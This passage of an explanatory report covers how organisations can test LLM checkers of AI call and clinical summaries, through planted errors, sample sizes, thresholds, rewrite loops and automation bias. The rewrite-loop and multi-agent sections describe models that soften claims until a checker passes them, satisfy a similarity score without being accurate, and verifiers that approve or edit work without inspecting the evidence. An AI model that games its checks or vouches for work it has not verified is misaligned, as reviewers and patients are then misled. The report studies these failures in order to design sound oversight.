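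Missing facts were the most common problem, but some notes also made a tentative statement sound certain. In one consultation, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a contusion as a definite diagnosis. If an organisation used that note as its answer key, it would penalise a checker for flagging the same false certainty in a summary. If the nurse in the invented call had forgotten to write down the penicillin reaction, a test based on her note would count it as a false alarm when the checker correctly flagged that the summary had left the reaction out.

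Like any error rate, the 100% figure depends on the standard used. A single model audited the notes under strict rules, and the British notes were brief by design, which increased the number of missing facts. A more lenient audit would probably have found some notes acceptable, but seven to eleven material discrepancies per note is too many to ignore.

The researchers instead used the fact lists described earlier, which a model drew up from the transcripts alone. The model had to support each fact with a quotation, and there were three further checks for unsupported facts, poor judgements about importance, and information from outside the transcript. For 27 consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, the model found 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' lists. Across all 30 such consultations, it also found 13 important facts that were missing from the human lists.

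The method worked less well at first on transcripts of recorded speech. The first version left serious faults in the fact lists for 19 of 57 British consultations, partly because it listed garbled passages as definite facts. After several corrections to the prompt and procedure, the researchers had to discard only four lists. An organisation working with phone calls should expect similar problems and have someone check the important facts against the audio.

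### Agreeing on which errors are serious

To find out whether its checker catches the dangerous errors, an organisation also needs a consistent way to grade them. Two models from the same family graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral without written guidance, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

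Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with a series of tests. An error is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent clinician to do something different, or if it removes a safety net. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader torn between two grades chooses the lower one. With this rubric, agreement rose to 0.662.

The second comparison used models from two different companies and 683 details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. When the researchers applied the rubric in a design closer to the original, agreement was between 0.50 and 0.56, which suggests that the rubric accounts for much of the gain. The rubric also made the models grade more severely. On one set of details, a model graded 64% as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% for the same model family without it.

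Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, used the rubric to grade separate samples of scribe errors. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and differed by one grade in the other seven.

The test of whether the next reader would act differently also works outside medicine. On a debt-advice line, recording a £15 payment offer as £50 would be critical, because a creditor could act on it. Misspelling the client's street name might be critical in a letter but peripheral in an internal note.

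### A test procedure

A sound test has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, with examples and severity grades.
2. Plant known errors of each type in corrected summaries of real calls.
3. Measure detection and false alarms, with separate detection rates for each type of error and each grade of severity.
4. Have people review a random sample of the summaries that the checker passes, as well as those it flags.
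5. Repeat the test whenever any part of the system changes.

The written standard has to settle borderline cases, such as whether "allergic to penicillin" is an acceptable summary of "penicillin gives me a rash". Unlike Cresta's researchers, an organisation should keep such cases in its test and report them separately.

The standard also has to define the terms in the checker's own prompt. A Philips trial showed what can go wrong. It was part of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test medical AI with help from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, published in October 2025, describes how Philips used an LLM judge to score the concluding summaries of radiology reports, which were written reports rather than calls. Two radiologists saw the judge's scores for 70 summaries and said whether they agreed.

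| What the judge scored | Radiologists' verdicts that agreed |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 84% |
| Groundedness (whether the summary is based on the report's findings) | 78% |
| Accuracy | 75% |
| Completeness | 65% |

The judge tended to treat an omission as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted it as a failure of completeness. An organisation that relied on the judge's scores could conclude that its summariser was inventing findings when it was leaving them out, and then try to fix the wrong problem. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended a next step, even when the radiologists considered the recommendation inappropriate. The report calls for clearer definitions and more detailed guidance for automated judges.

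### Planting the errors

The test should start with real summaries that people have corrected against the call. The tester then copies each summary and changes one thing in each copy, so that only that change can explain a difference in the checker's verdict. A correct summary of the nurse's call could produce four test copies: one lists the husband's warfarin as the caller's, one adds a finding of a soft abdomen, one says the ibuprofen was advised, and one leaves out the penicillin reaction. The test also includes the unaltered summary, to measure false alarms.

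Planted errors need to be as plausible as the summariser's own mistakes. The test should also include harmless changes of wording, because a checker that flags "sore stomach" in place of "stomach pain" will waste reviewers' time. One of Philips's aims was to find out whether its judge would ignore edits with no clinical meaning.

Omissions are the hardest errors to plant because a note may state the same fact in several places. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Someone should read the whole altered summary before using it in the test.

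Detection rates need to be reported separately for each type of error, because the overall rate depends on how many of each type the tester plants. Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong doses and 10% of omissions. If the tester plants equal numbers of both, the overall rate is about 53%. If four-fifths of the planted errors are wrong doses, the overall rate for the same checker is 78%.

### How many errors are enough?

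Suppose a checker catches all 300 planted errors of one type. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a checker that occasionally misses errors can get through a test without missing any. If its true miss rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses none of n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

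(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an organisation plants 300 errors in summaries and the checker catches all of them, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than about 1% of errors like those.

| Planted errors, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These numbers apply to each type of error separately. If the organisation spreads 300 errors evenly across ten types, it has only 30 of each, and a checker that catches all 30 wrong doses could still miss almost one in ten in real use. The errors should also come from many different calls. Ten errors planted in summaries of the same call provide less information than ten from different calls, because one confusing transcript could affect them all.

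Most checkers will miss some errors, so the detection rate should be reported as a range. If a checker catches 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires enough correct summaries. In the study of omissions, the fact-listing pipeline wrongly flagged 3 of 112 clean notes, or 2.7%, but the 95% range was 0.9% to 7.6%. For a service with 1,000 correct summaries a day, that range means between 9 and 76 unnecessary reviews a day.

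The MHRA pilot also shows why a perfect score on one measure is not enough. A tool that answers doctors' questions from official guidelines gave no invented answers in 413 tests, though the true rate could still be about 0.7%. But it failed to answer 35 questions (8.5%), which the MHRA report attributes to the tool's strict safety rules. Similarly, a checker could avoid missing any errors by flagging every summary.

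### Reviewing what the checker passed

Planted errors only test whether the checker catches mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, people have to review real summaries, including some that the checker passed.

Suppose a checker handles 1,000 summaries in a month and flags 100. Reviewers find that 60 of those 100 are faulty. They also check a random 300 of the 900 that passed and find 12 faulty, or 4%. If the rest are similar, about 36 of the 900 contain an error. The estimated detection rate is therefore

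60 / (60 + 36) ≈ 63%

Because the reviewers checked only a sample, the true number of faulty summaries among the 900 could be anywhere from about 21 to 62, which would put the detection rate between 49% and 74%. If they had looked only at the flagged summaries, they would have known that 60% of the flags were right, but nothing about the errors the checker missed.

In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), Tortus explains that notes scoring below a quality threshold can go to a clinical administrator for review. This helps to investigate known problems, but it can't reveal errors in notes that score well. Tortus stores the notes for at most 14 days, so an organisation with a similar policy would need to draw its random sample within that time.

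Reviewers should receive flagged and passed summaries in a random order, without the checker's verdict or any suggestion of what might be wrong. In the study that counted scribe errors, clinicians accepted almost every suspected error they were shown. Reviewers also need the recording to catch transcription errors.

Even careful reviewers will miss some errors and disagree about others. Fox and colleagues cite two studies that show this. In the first, by a scribe vendor, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. In the second, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were real. Two people should independently review at least part of the sample, and the organisation should report how often they disagreed.

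### Thresholds set in testing may fail in use

Many checkers score each summary and flag those that fall below a threshold the organisation chooses. A threshold that works on planted errors may not work on ordinary summaries. Fox and colleagues tested this by running three of their checkers on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The panel had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174. The consultations were staged, but the scribes had made the mistakes themselves.

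| Checker and what it flags | Planted omissions: detected | Planted omissions: false alarms | Scribes' notes: detected | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, score below 8 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-listing pipeline, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact listing in a single call, score below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

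All three checkers flagged more of the scribes' notes than of the notes in the planted test, whether or not the panel had found an omission. The most likely reason is that the clean notes in the planted test had been repaired until they covered the listed facts, whereas a scribe's note usually leaves out several. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each scribe's note, compared with 1.1 in the planted test. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict panel had not counted, so the actual false-alarm rates may be lower.

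The researchers recalibrated the single-call checker using its scores on the scribes' notes. In the planted test, at least 90% of clean notes had scored 10, but only 55.8% of the scribes' 174 notes without a verified error did, so flagging every score below 10 caused far too many false alarms. Flagging only scores below 8 reduced false alarms from 44.2% to 5.2%, but also reduced detection from 85.1% to 32.2%. That was still slightly better than the ordinary judge, which detected 29.9% with almost twice as many false alarms. The researchers did not recalibrate the pipeline.

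The new threshold was chosen and tested on the same 261 notes, which tends to make the result look better than it would be on new ones. An organisation should choose its threshold on one set of reviewed summaries and measure the results on another. It should do this separately for each summariser, because with the original threshold the single call's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

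Tortus saw a similar difference between test conditions and ordinary use when it tested its correction loop for the MHRA programme. It measured the share of notes containing unsupported text that could affect a clinical decision. The loop reduced that share from 56% to 13% in simulated consultations and from 39% to 17% in real ones. Part of the difference arose because the simulated tests included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, which real users rarely give.

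Tortus wrote this account, and the results are not the MHRA's position. Automated checks flagged unsupported text, and an LLM judge assessed whether it could affect care, so an invented sentence that the automated checks missed would not count against the loop. Tortus also excluded omissions from the study to keep the analysis manageable. Using real consultations made the test more realistic but did not provide an independent set of correct answers.

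### Testing again after a change

The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the checker model, summariser, speech recogniser, prompt or note template, because any of these can change the results. It should keep a fixed set of planted errors for these repeat tests and never use that set to improve the prompt. It should also add recent calls to each test, because callers and their problems change.

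Running the old and new versions on the same summaries makes small differences easier to see. Suppose the new version misses 12 errors that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. Testing each version on separate summaries requires many more of them. With the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again, the share of faulty notes could be anywhere from 20.5% to 36.6%, a range too wide to distinguish two products that differ by ten points.

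The organisation may not know when a change has happened. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for the three scribes they tested, so they could identify them only by date. A contract can require the vendor to announce updates in advance. Without that clause, the organisation would have to run its fixed test regularly and investigate any sudden change in the results.

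## What happens when software acts on the checker's verdict by itself?

Software can act on a verdict within seconds, for example by filing a summary that passes or rewriting one that fails. Nobody compares the summary with the call first, so the result depends on how often pass and fail verdicts are right.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

Suppose a service produces 10,000 summaries, of which 2,000 are faulty, and its checker flags 70% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the correct ones. The checker then flags 1,400 faulty summaries and 800 correct ones. It passes the other 7,800, of which 600 are faulty, so 7.7% of the summaries that go straight into the record contain an error.

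| Faulty summaries | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Summaries flagged | Flags that are right | Passed summaries that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 2,200 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 2.7% | 708 | 69% | 16% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% | 1,060 | 7% | 0.3% |

The second row uses the rates Fox and colleagues measured for their fact-listing pipeline on planted omissions, and assumes every fault is an omission. Filing everything unchecked would give a 20% error rate, so that checker removes only about a fifth of the risk.

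The checker is as good in the last row as in the first, but the summariser is much better, so only 70 of the 1,060 flags are right. Software that rewrote every flagged summary would alter about 14 correct summaries for each faulty one. An organisation that upgrades its summariser could turn a useful automatic correction into a harmful one without changing the checker.

### How a rewriting loop works

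For the invented consultation, a typical loop would go like this:

1. The checker flags "Takes warfarin" and adds feedback: "The caller's husband takes it."
2. The summariser receives the transcript, its draft and the feedback, and writes a new draft.
3. The checker reads the new draft.
4. The loop stops when the checker flags nothing or the drafts reach a fixed limit.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations Using a Multi-Agent Framework* is the closest published example from a call centre, although its loop cleans up transcripts and does not summarise them. The 2025 paper used 308 transcripts of calls to a company in the car industry. A model, either LLaMA-3-8B or Mistral-7B, had to remove filler words and add punctuation without rephrasing anything or swapping the speakers. Another model then ran a fixed program that compared each chunk of the result with the original words:

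similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Chunks that scored below 80% went back for correction up to twice. With LLaMA-3-8B, the share of chunks below 80% fell from 32.6% to 11.4% and then to 4.7%. With Mistral-7B, it fell from 60.2% to 31.1% and then to 19.5%.

The final score came from the same program that had given the feedback, so it shows that the models learned to satisfy the program, but not that their output was accurate. If a model changed "I do not want to cancel the policy" to "I do want to cancel the policy", the formula would give about 94%, and the chunk would pass. The final round raised LLaMA-3-8B's average similarity only from 89.3% to 89.6%, which suggests that many chunks rose just far enough to clear the threshold.

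*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores transcripts of spoken memory and language tests that help to detect Alzheimer's disease. One agent scores each answer, and a verifier agent checks the score against the transcript and explains any mistake. Both agents run on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, but the researchers compared the results with scores from human assessors. On the language and attention tests, the system's scores matched the human scores 85.5% of the time without the verifier and 90.5% with it.

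The improvement is real, though the test set had only 68 people and nearly all the gain came from two tasks. In one, people had to say what two things have in common, and the match rose from 64.7% to 82.3%. Most of the benefit came from the first retry. After three rounds, the system accepts the score even if the verifier still rejects it, so a summariser with the same rule could file a summary that its checker had just rejected.

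Fatehi and colleagues tested a loop in which a model wrote notes of synthetic consultations and revised them using feedback from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge accepted 74.8% of GPT-4.1's first drafts and 98.4% of its notes within three rounds. For a much smaller model, acceptance rose from 26.8% to 83.2% over five rounds. The judge came from a different company than either summariser, but it both gave the feedback and decided which notes to accept.

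The researchers therefore also compared the small model's notes with reference notes that the judge was never given. Of the 183 revised notes, 176 got a higher completeness score from the judge, but 165 had less wording in common with the reference note. The judge gave higher scores to notes that included every fact, whereas the reference notes were more selective. Reference notes have faults of their own, so the lower overlap doesn't show whether the notes got better or worse, and neither does the rise in acceptance.

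### Why retries weaken the gate

A loop gives an error several chances to escape. Suppose every draft of a call contains the same error, perhaps because the transcript is confusing, and the checker catches it 70% of the time, independently on each draft. With one attempt, the error escapes 30% of the time. With three attempts, it escapes unless the checker catches it every time:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The table applies this to the 10,000 summaries from the first example. Rewriting never fixes the faulty summaries, and the correct ones stay correct.

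| Attempt | Faulty summaries that pass | Correct summaries that pass | Share of these that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 7,200 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 420 | 720 | 37% |
| 3 | 294 | 72 | 80% |

After three attempts, 14% of all passed summaries are faulty, up from 7.7%. People have only 694 summaries left to review, down from 2,200, so a manager watching the review queue would think the system had improved. Recording how many attempts each summary needed would reveal the problem, because most of those that passed on the third attempt are faulty.

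Fewer errors get through if the checker makes the same mistakes each time, as judges tend to do when they assess the same text repeatedly. A checker that always catches the same 70% of errors lets through 30%, however many drafts it reads. New drafts differ in wording, so the true figure probably lies between 30% and 66%.

It also matters whether a new draft is a fresh chance to get the call right. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the share of accepted drafts that are wrong when software retries until the checker accepts one:

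share wrong = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − r))

Let e be the chance that a draft is faulty, a the chance that the checker accepts a faulty draft, and r the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the software requests a new draft after each rejection, the chance that an accepted draft is faulty is ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − r)). With e = 20%, a = 30% and r = 10%, that is 7.7%, the same as with no retries. The formula assumes that every draft has the same chance of being faulty, whatever happened on earlier attempts.

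That assumption is too generous because some calls are harder than others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when models rewrote code until it passed a set of tests, they solved easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, code that passed was more likely to be wrong. A call with a bad line or several speakers would be the equivalent of a harder task for a summariser.

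### Corrections that add errors

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a check-and-rewrite loop affects statements that were already correct. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times.

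They then examined all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass. Only 284 were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched a different source or a different version of the guidelines. After grouping repeats of the same claim, the researchers traced what rewriting did to each:

| What happened | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims rejected by mistake |
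|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim made narrower or weaker | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept, still rejected at the end, or mixed results | 9 | 25 |

Rewriting turned a fifth of the wrongly rejected claims into errors. The loop still ended with no rejected claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search method. That can happen either because the model has fixed an error or because it has weakened a claim until the checker passes it. In the nurse's call, the summariser could replace "Advised ibuprofen" with "Discussed pain relief". The new sentence is true and would pass, but the doctor would no longer learn that the nurse had considered ibuprofen and withdrawn it.

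Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors in claims that the checker was still rejecting at the end, not errors it had accepted. Corrections had introduced 35% of those counted errors. The researchers estimated from an expert's blind review of 100 accepted claims that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. The range is wide, from 95 to 963, but 452 is well above the 284 errors that the checker caught.

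Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, work out when a rewrite is worth the risk. Their tests used questions about company finances and three open models of moderate size. They counted the facts that a complete answer needed, then measured how many missing or wrong facts a rewrite recovered and how many correct ones it damaged:

gain = m × f − (1 − m) × d

Rewriting recovers as many facts as it damages when m = d / (f + d), where m is the share of facts that the draft omits or gets wrong, f is the share of those that rewriting recovers, and d is the share of correct facts that it damages. On one set of questions, f was 14.2% and d was 9.5%, so rewriting every draft would help only if more than 40% of the drafts' facts were missing or wrong. On another set, the threshold was 54%.

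A call summary is usually much better than that. If a summary needed 100 facts and had 90 of them right, rewriting at the first set's rates would recover 1.4 facts and damage 8.6. A stronger model would probably do less damage, so an organisation should measure how often rewriting recovers and damages facts in its own summaries before it lets software rewrite them.

Revision did less damage when the model could make only small edits. A general instruction to check and revise the answer recovered 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. The researchers' method recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. It first estimates whether a draft needs repair, then points the model to the relevant passage and allows only a supported addition or a local replacement. In a test of 1,147 calculation questions, removing the limit on edit size lowered accuracy to about 69.0%, below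 the 70.2% for unrevised drafts.

Fatehi and colleagues reached a similar solution for clinical notes. When the small model corrected one section, it sometimes spoiled another, for example by copying text from the plan into the assessment. Telling it to leave the good sections alone did not stop this, so the researchers had software copy the unflagged sections unchanged from the previous draft. The model can still spoil correct sentences within a flagged section.

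### When agents ignore the evidence

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide a task, and one often checks the others' work. The studies below cover coding, computer tasks and investigations rather than calls, but they show how such a system can fail even when one agent checks the work.

A verifier may approve work without inspecting the evidence, as some did in *TeamBench* (2026). When the verifiers in that study gave a verdict, their false-accept rate was 49.4%. In another 942 cases, they gave no verdict. Some verifiers also edited the work they were supposed to judge, and these edits lowered the score of nearly correct work by about 10 points.

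Agents can also fail to act on evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Harder tasks could make both the work and the verification fail, so the comparison doesn't prove that bad verification caused the failures.

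Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents checked their own work on computer tasks. On average, they detected 61% of their wrong results and repaired about half of the errors they detected, so roughly 70% of the wrong results stayed wrong.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents did about as well after being told once which tests had failed as after three rounds of being told only that their work had failed. A checker should therefore return the false claim and the relevant turn of the call, because a bare "fail" doesn't identify what to correct.

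The checker's quality also matters. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared reviewers of different strengths. A mid-range model from another family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and damaged no correct answers. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers but doubled the number of tokens used. A loop with such a reviewer would look safe because it damaged no answers, even though it corrected none.

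### When a model changes without notice

Fatehi and colleagues point out that a provider can change how its hosted model behaves, whereas a model that an organisation runs itself stays fixed. If a change makes the checker's verdicts more lenient, an automatic system has no reviewer who might notice.

Suppose an update lowers the checker's detection rate in the first example from 70% to 50% and leaves its false-alarm rate at 10%. The checker now flags 1,800 summaries instead of 2,200, and 12% of the summaries it passes are faulty. Unless the organisation repeats its fixed test, it can't tell this drop in flags from an improvement in the summariser.

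### Block, flag, delete or escalate

When the checker flags a summary, the organisation can do more than rewrite it. The table shows how other actions would affect the 2,200 flagged summaries in the first example.

| Action | The 1,400 faulty summaries | The 800 correct summaries | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stay out of the record | Wait for no good reason | Nobody has a record when they need one |
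| Flag | Enter the record with a warning | Enter with a false warning | The reader overlooks or dismisses the warning |
| Delete the flagged claim | Lose the claim, if the checker found the right one | Lose a true statement | An error becomes an omission |
| Escalate | Go to a person or a stronger model | Also go there | The queue grows, or the stronger model makes the same mistake |

Blocking is the safest choice when a wrong summary would do more harm than a late one, but the system still needs a way to produce a summary eventually. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) accepted 91.4% of artificial clinical notes within three rounds and discarded the other 128. Discarding works for test data, but a helpline can't discard a real call. The blocked summaries would also tend to be those of complicated calls, for which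 the next adviser most needs a record.

A missing verdict should also block the summary or send it to a person. If the software files every summary the checker has not rejected, a checker crash or timeout counts as a pass.

Software can use the checker's severity grades to determine which flags block a summary. *CAF-Gen* (2026), which used models to build structured versions of arguments, separated blocking "errors" from non-blocking "suggestions" because its reviewer was sometimes too strict. On a nurse advice line, a wrong drug or a missing allergy could block the summary, while an awkward heading would only produce a warning.

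Deleting flagged claims is quick and can't introduce invented details, but it can remove many true statements. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 20 claims each, 3% of the claims are false, and the checker flags 70% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. Deleting every flagged claim removes 420 false statements and 388 true ones. If one of the true ones is "Penicillin gives the caller a rash", the software has created an omission, the kind of error that checkers are worst at finding. Deletion is better suited to invented details of little value, such as an unsupported closing comment, than to allergies, doses or advice.

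Escalation can send the call to a stronger model before it reaches a person. Fatehi and colleagues let their small model write every note first and sent the 62 that the judge rejected to GPT-4.1. The same judge accepted the final notes for 249 of 250 consultations. This approach cost about 20 cents per note, compared with 12 cents for using GPT-4.1 from the start, because the extra rounds needed more checking.

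A stronger model can also help decide which accepted claims a person should see. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 claims that the smaller model had accepted. It disputed 11 claims, and 3 of those were wrong. In a random sample of 89 claims it did not dispute, 2 were wrong. The numbers are small, but a reviewer would find errors far faster among the disputed claims.

After a fixed number of rewrites, a person should review the summary. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), which used models to prepare test data about people's lives, allowed three rewrites with specific feedback and then sent the text for manual review. One rewrite is a more cautious limit for a high-stakes call, because most of the benefit in the study by Kang and colleagues came from the first. The reviewer should receive the original draft, the rewrite, the flagged claim and the relevant part of the call, so that a bad correction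 can't hide what the summariser first wrote.

Some calls will need a person from the start. The content filter used by GPT-4.1's provider blocked two of the 250 transcripts. Both concerned trauma and self-harm, which are common subjects on a crisis line.

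## Do people still catch errors after a checker has passed the summary?

The usual reassurance about AI scribes, as Fox and colleagues note, is that a clinician signs every note. Helplines and advice services mostly rely on the call-taker in the same way. A validation agent may add a "checked" mark, highlighted sentences or links to the transcript to the summary that the clinician or call-taker sees. Using one AI to check another has spread well beyond calls. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI that found British business leaders using one AI to fact-check another.

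### What reviewers miss on their own

Reviewers miss many errors even when no checker has passed the text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

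According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited, and only one physician caught all four errors. Five noticed that the reply about the child left out the emergency. They caught that omission about as often as the other errors, although omissions are usually harder to spot.

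The physicians liked the tool, and 90% said they trusted its performance. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a checker that removes most errors could make reviewers worse at finding the rest. But the test did not involve a conversation, and the errors were bad advice rather than departures from a transcript.

Some users also skip the checking. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least once a week. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line. This is their own estimate, so the true share may be lower. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less. Thirty-six of the 56 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient.

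Thorough checking takes time even when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed only about 8% of the content. Their review time did not fall, because they still had to check everything. A busy reviewer therefore has a strong reason to skip some of the reading when a checker has passed the summary.

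### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than they would otherwise apply. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

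A checker that has been right all week could build trust in the same way. Its pass is also a suggestion to the reviewer that the summary is fit to sign. Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but the best of them still got more than half of those images wrong.

### A second AI vouches for the first

The experiment most similar to showing people a checker's verdict used facts from news articles, not call summaries. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. Some answers were short, such as the location of a study, and others summarised its findings. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

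One group could open the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The third group saw an explanation from a second AI, which the instructions described as "a different AI" that would check the answer.

| What people saw | Seconds per judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
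| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Second AI's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the group averages. Accuracy counts the correct answers that people accepted and the wrong ones that they rejected. Acceptance counts the correct answers and the wrong ones that they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers, which leaves

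wrong answers caught = (30% + accuracy − acceptance) / 60%

For the third group, that is (30% + 80.8% − 86.5%) / 60%, or about 40%. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because most of the answers were correct. The differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but the difference in wrong answers caught was too large for that.

People who saw the explanation also trusted the first AI more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. They trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. They were more likely to accept answers mainly when those answers combined several pieces of information, as most call summaries do.

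The second AI was not a fair checker because its prompt told it to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The result is therefore best read as showing what happens when a checker passes an error and gives a persuasive reason. The third group also had no access to the article, and professionals with something at stake might have been more suspicious.

### Showing the evidence without a verdict

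Showing people a checker's evidence seems to be safer than showing them its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Ten separate groups worked either without the AI fact-checker or with different parts of its output. The main results cover the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, so people had good reason not to follow it.

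People were right 69.3% of the time when working alone and 73.3% of the time when given search results and selected quotations. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, people did significantly worse than with no help, so the two effects largely cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. A verdict alone caused no clear harm, which suggests that a "pass" on its own may mislead people less than one with a fluent explanation.

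These effects changed with practice. In a later round, people working alone were much better at the task than before, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing people the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall. An organisation that tests its display on new staff should therefore test it again once those staff are experienced.

Links to the source are another way to show evidence, but reviewers don't always use them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered questions about patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the medical record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. The summary did not significantly reduce the time they took (9.45 minutes with it, 10.30 without)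 or change their accuracy. When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and some physicians asked to see each source by hovering over the text instead.

In *HoT* (2025), people verified a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when highlights marked the supporting facts. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

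In the summary of the nurse's call, linking "Advised ibuprofen" only to the best-matching turn would make that false statement look correct. It would be safer to link it to every mention of ibuprofen or painkillers, including the turn in which the nurse withdrew her suggestion.

### Flags that direct attention

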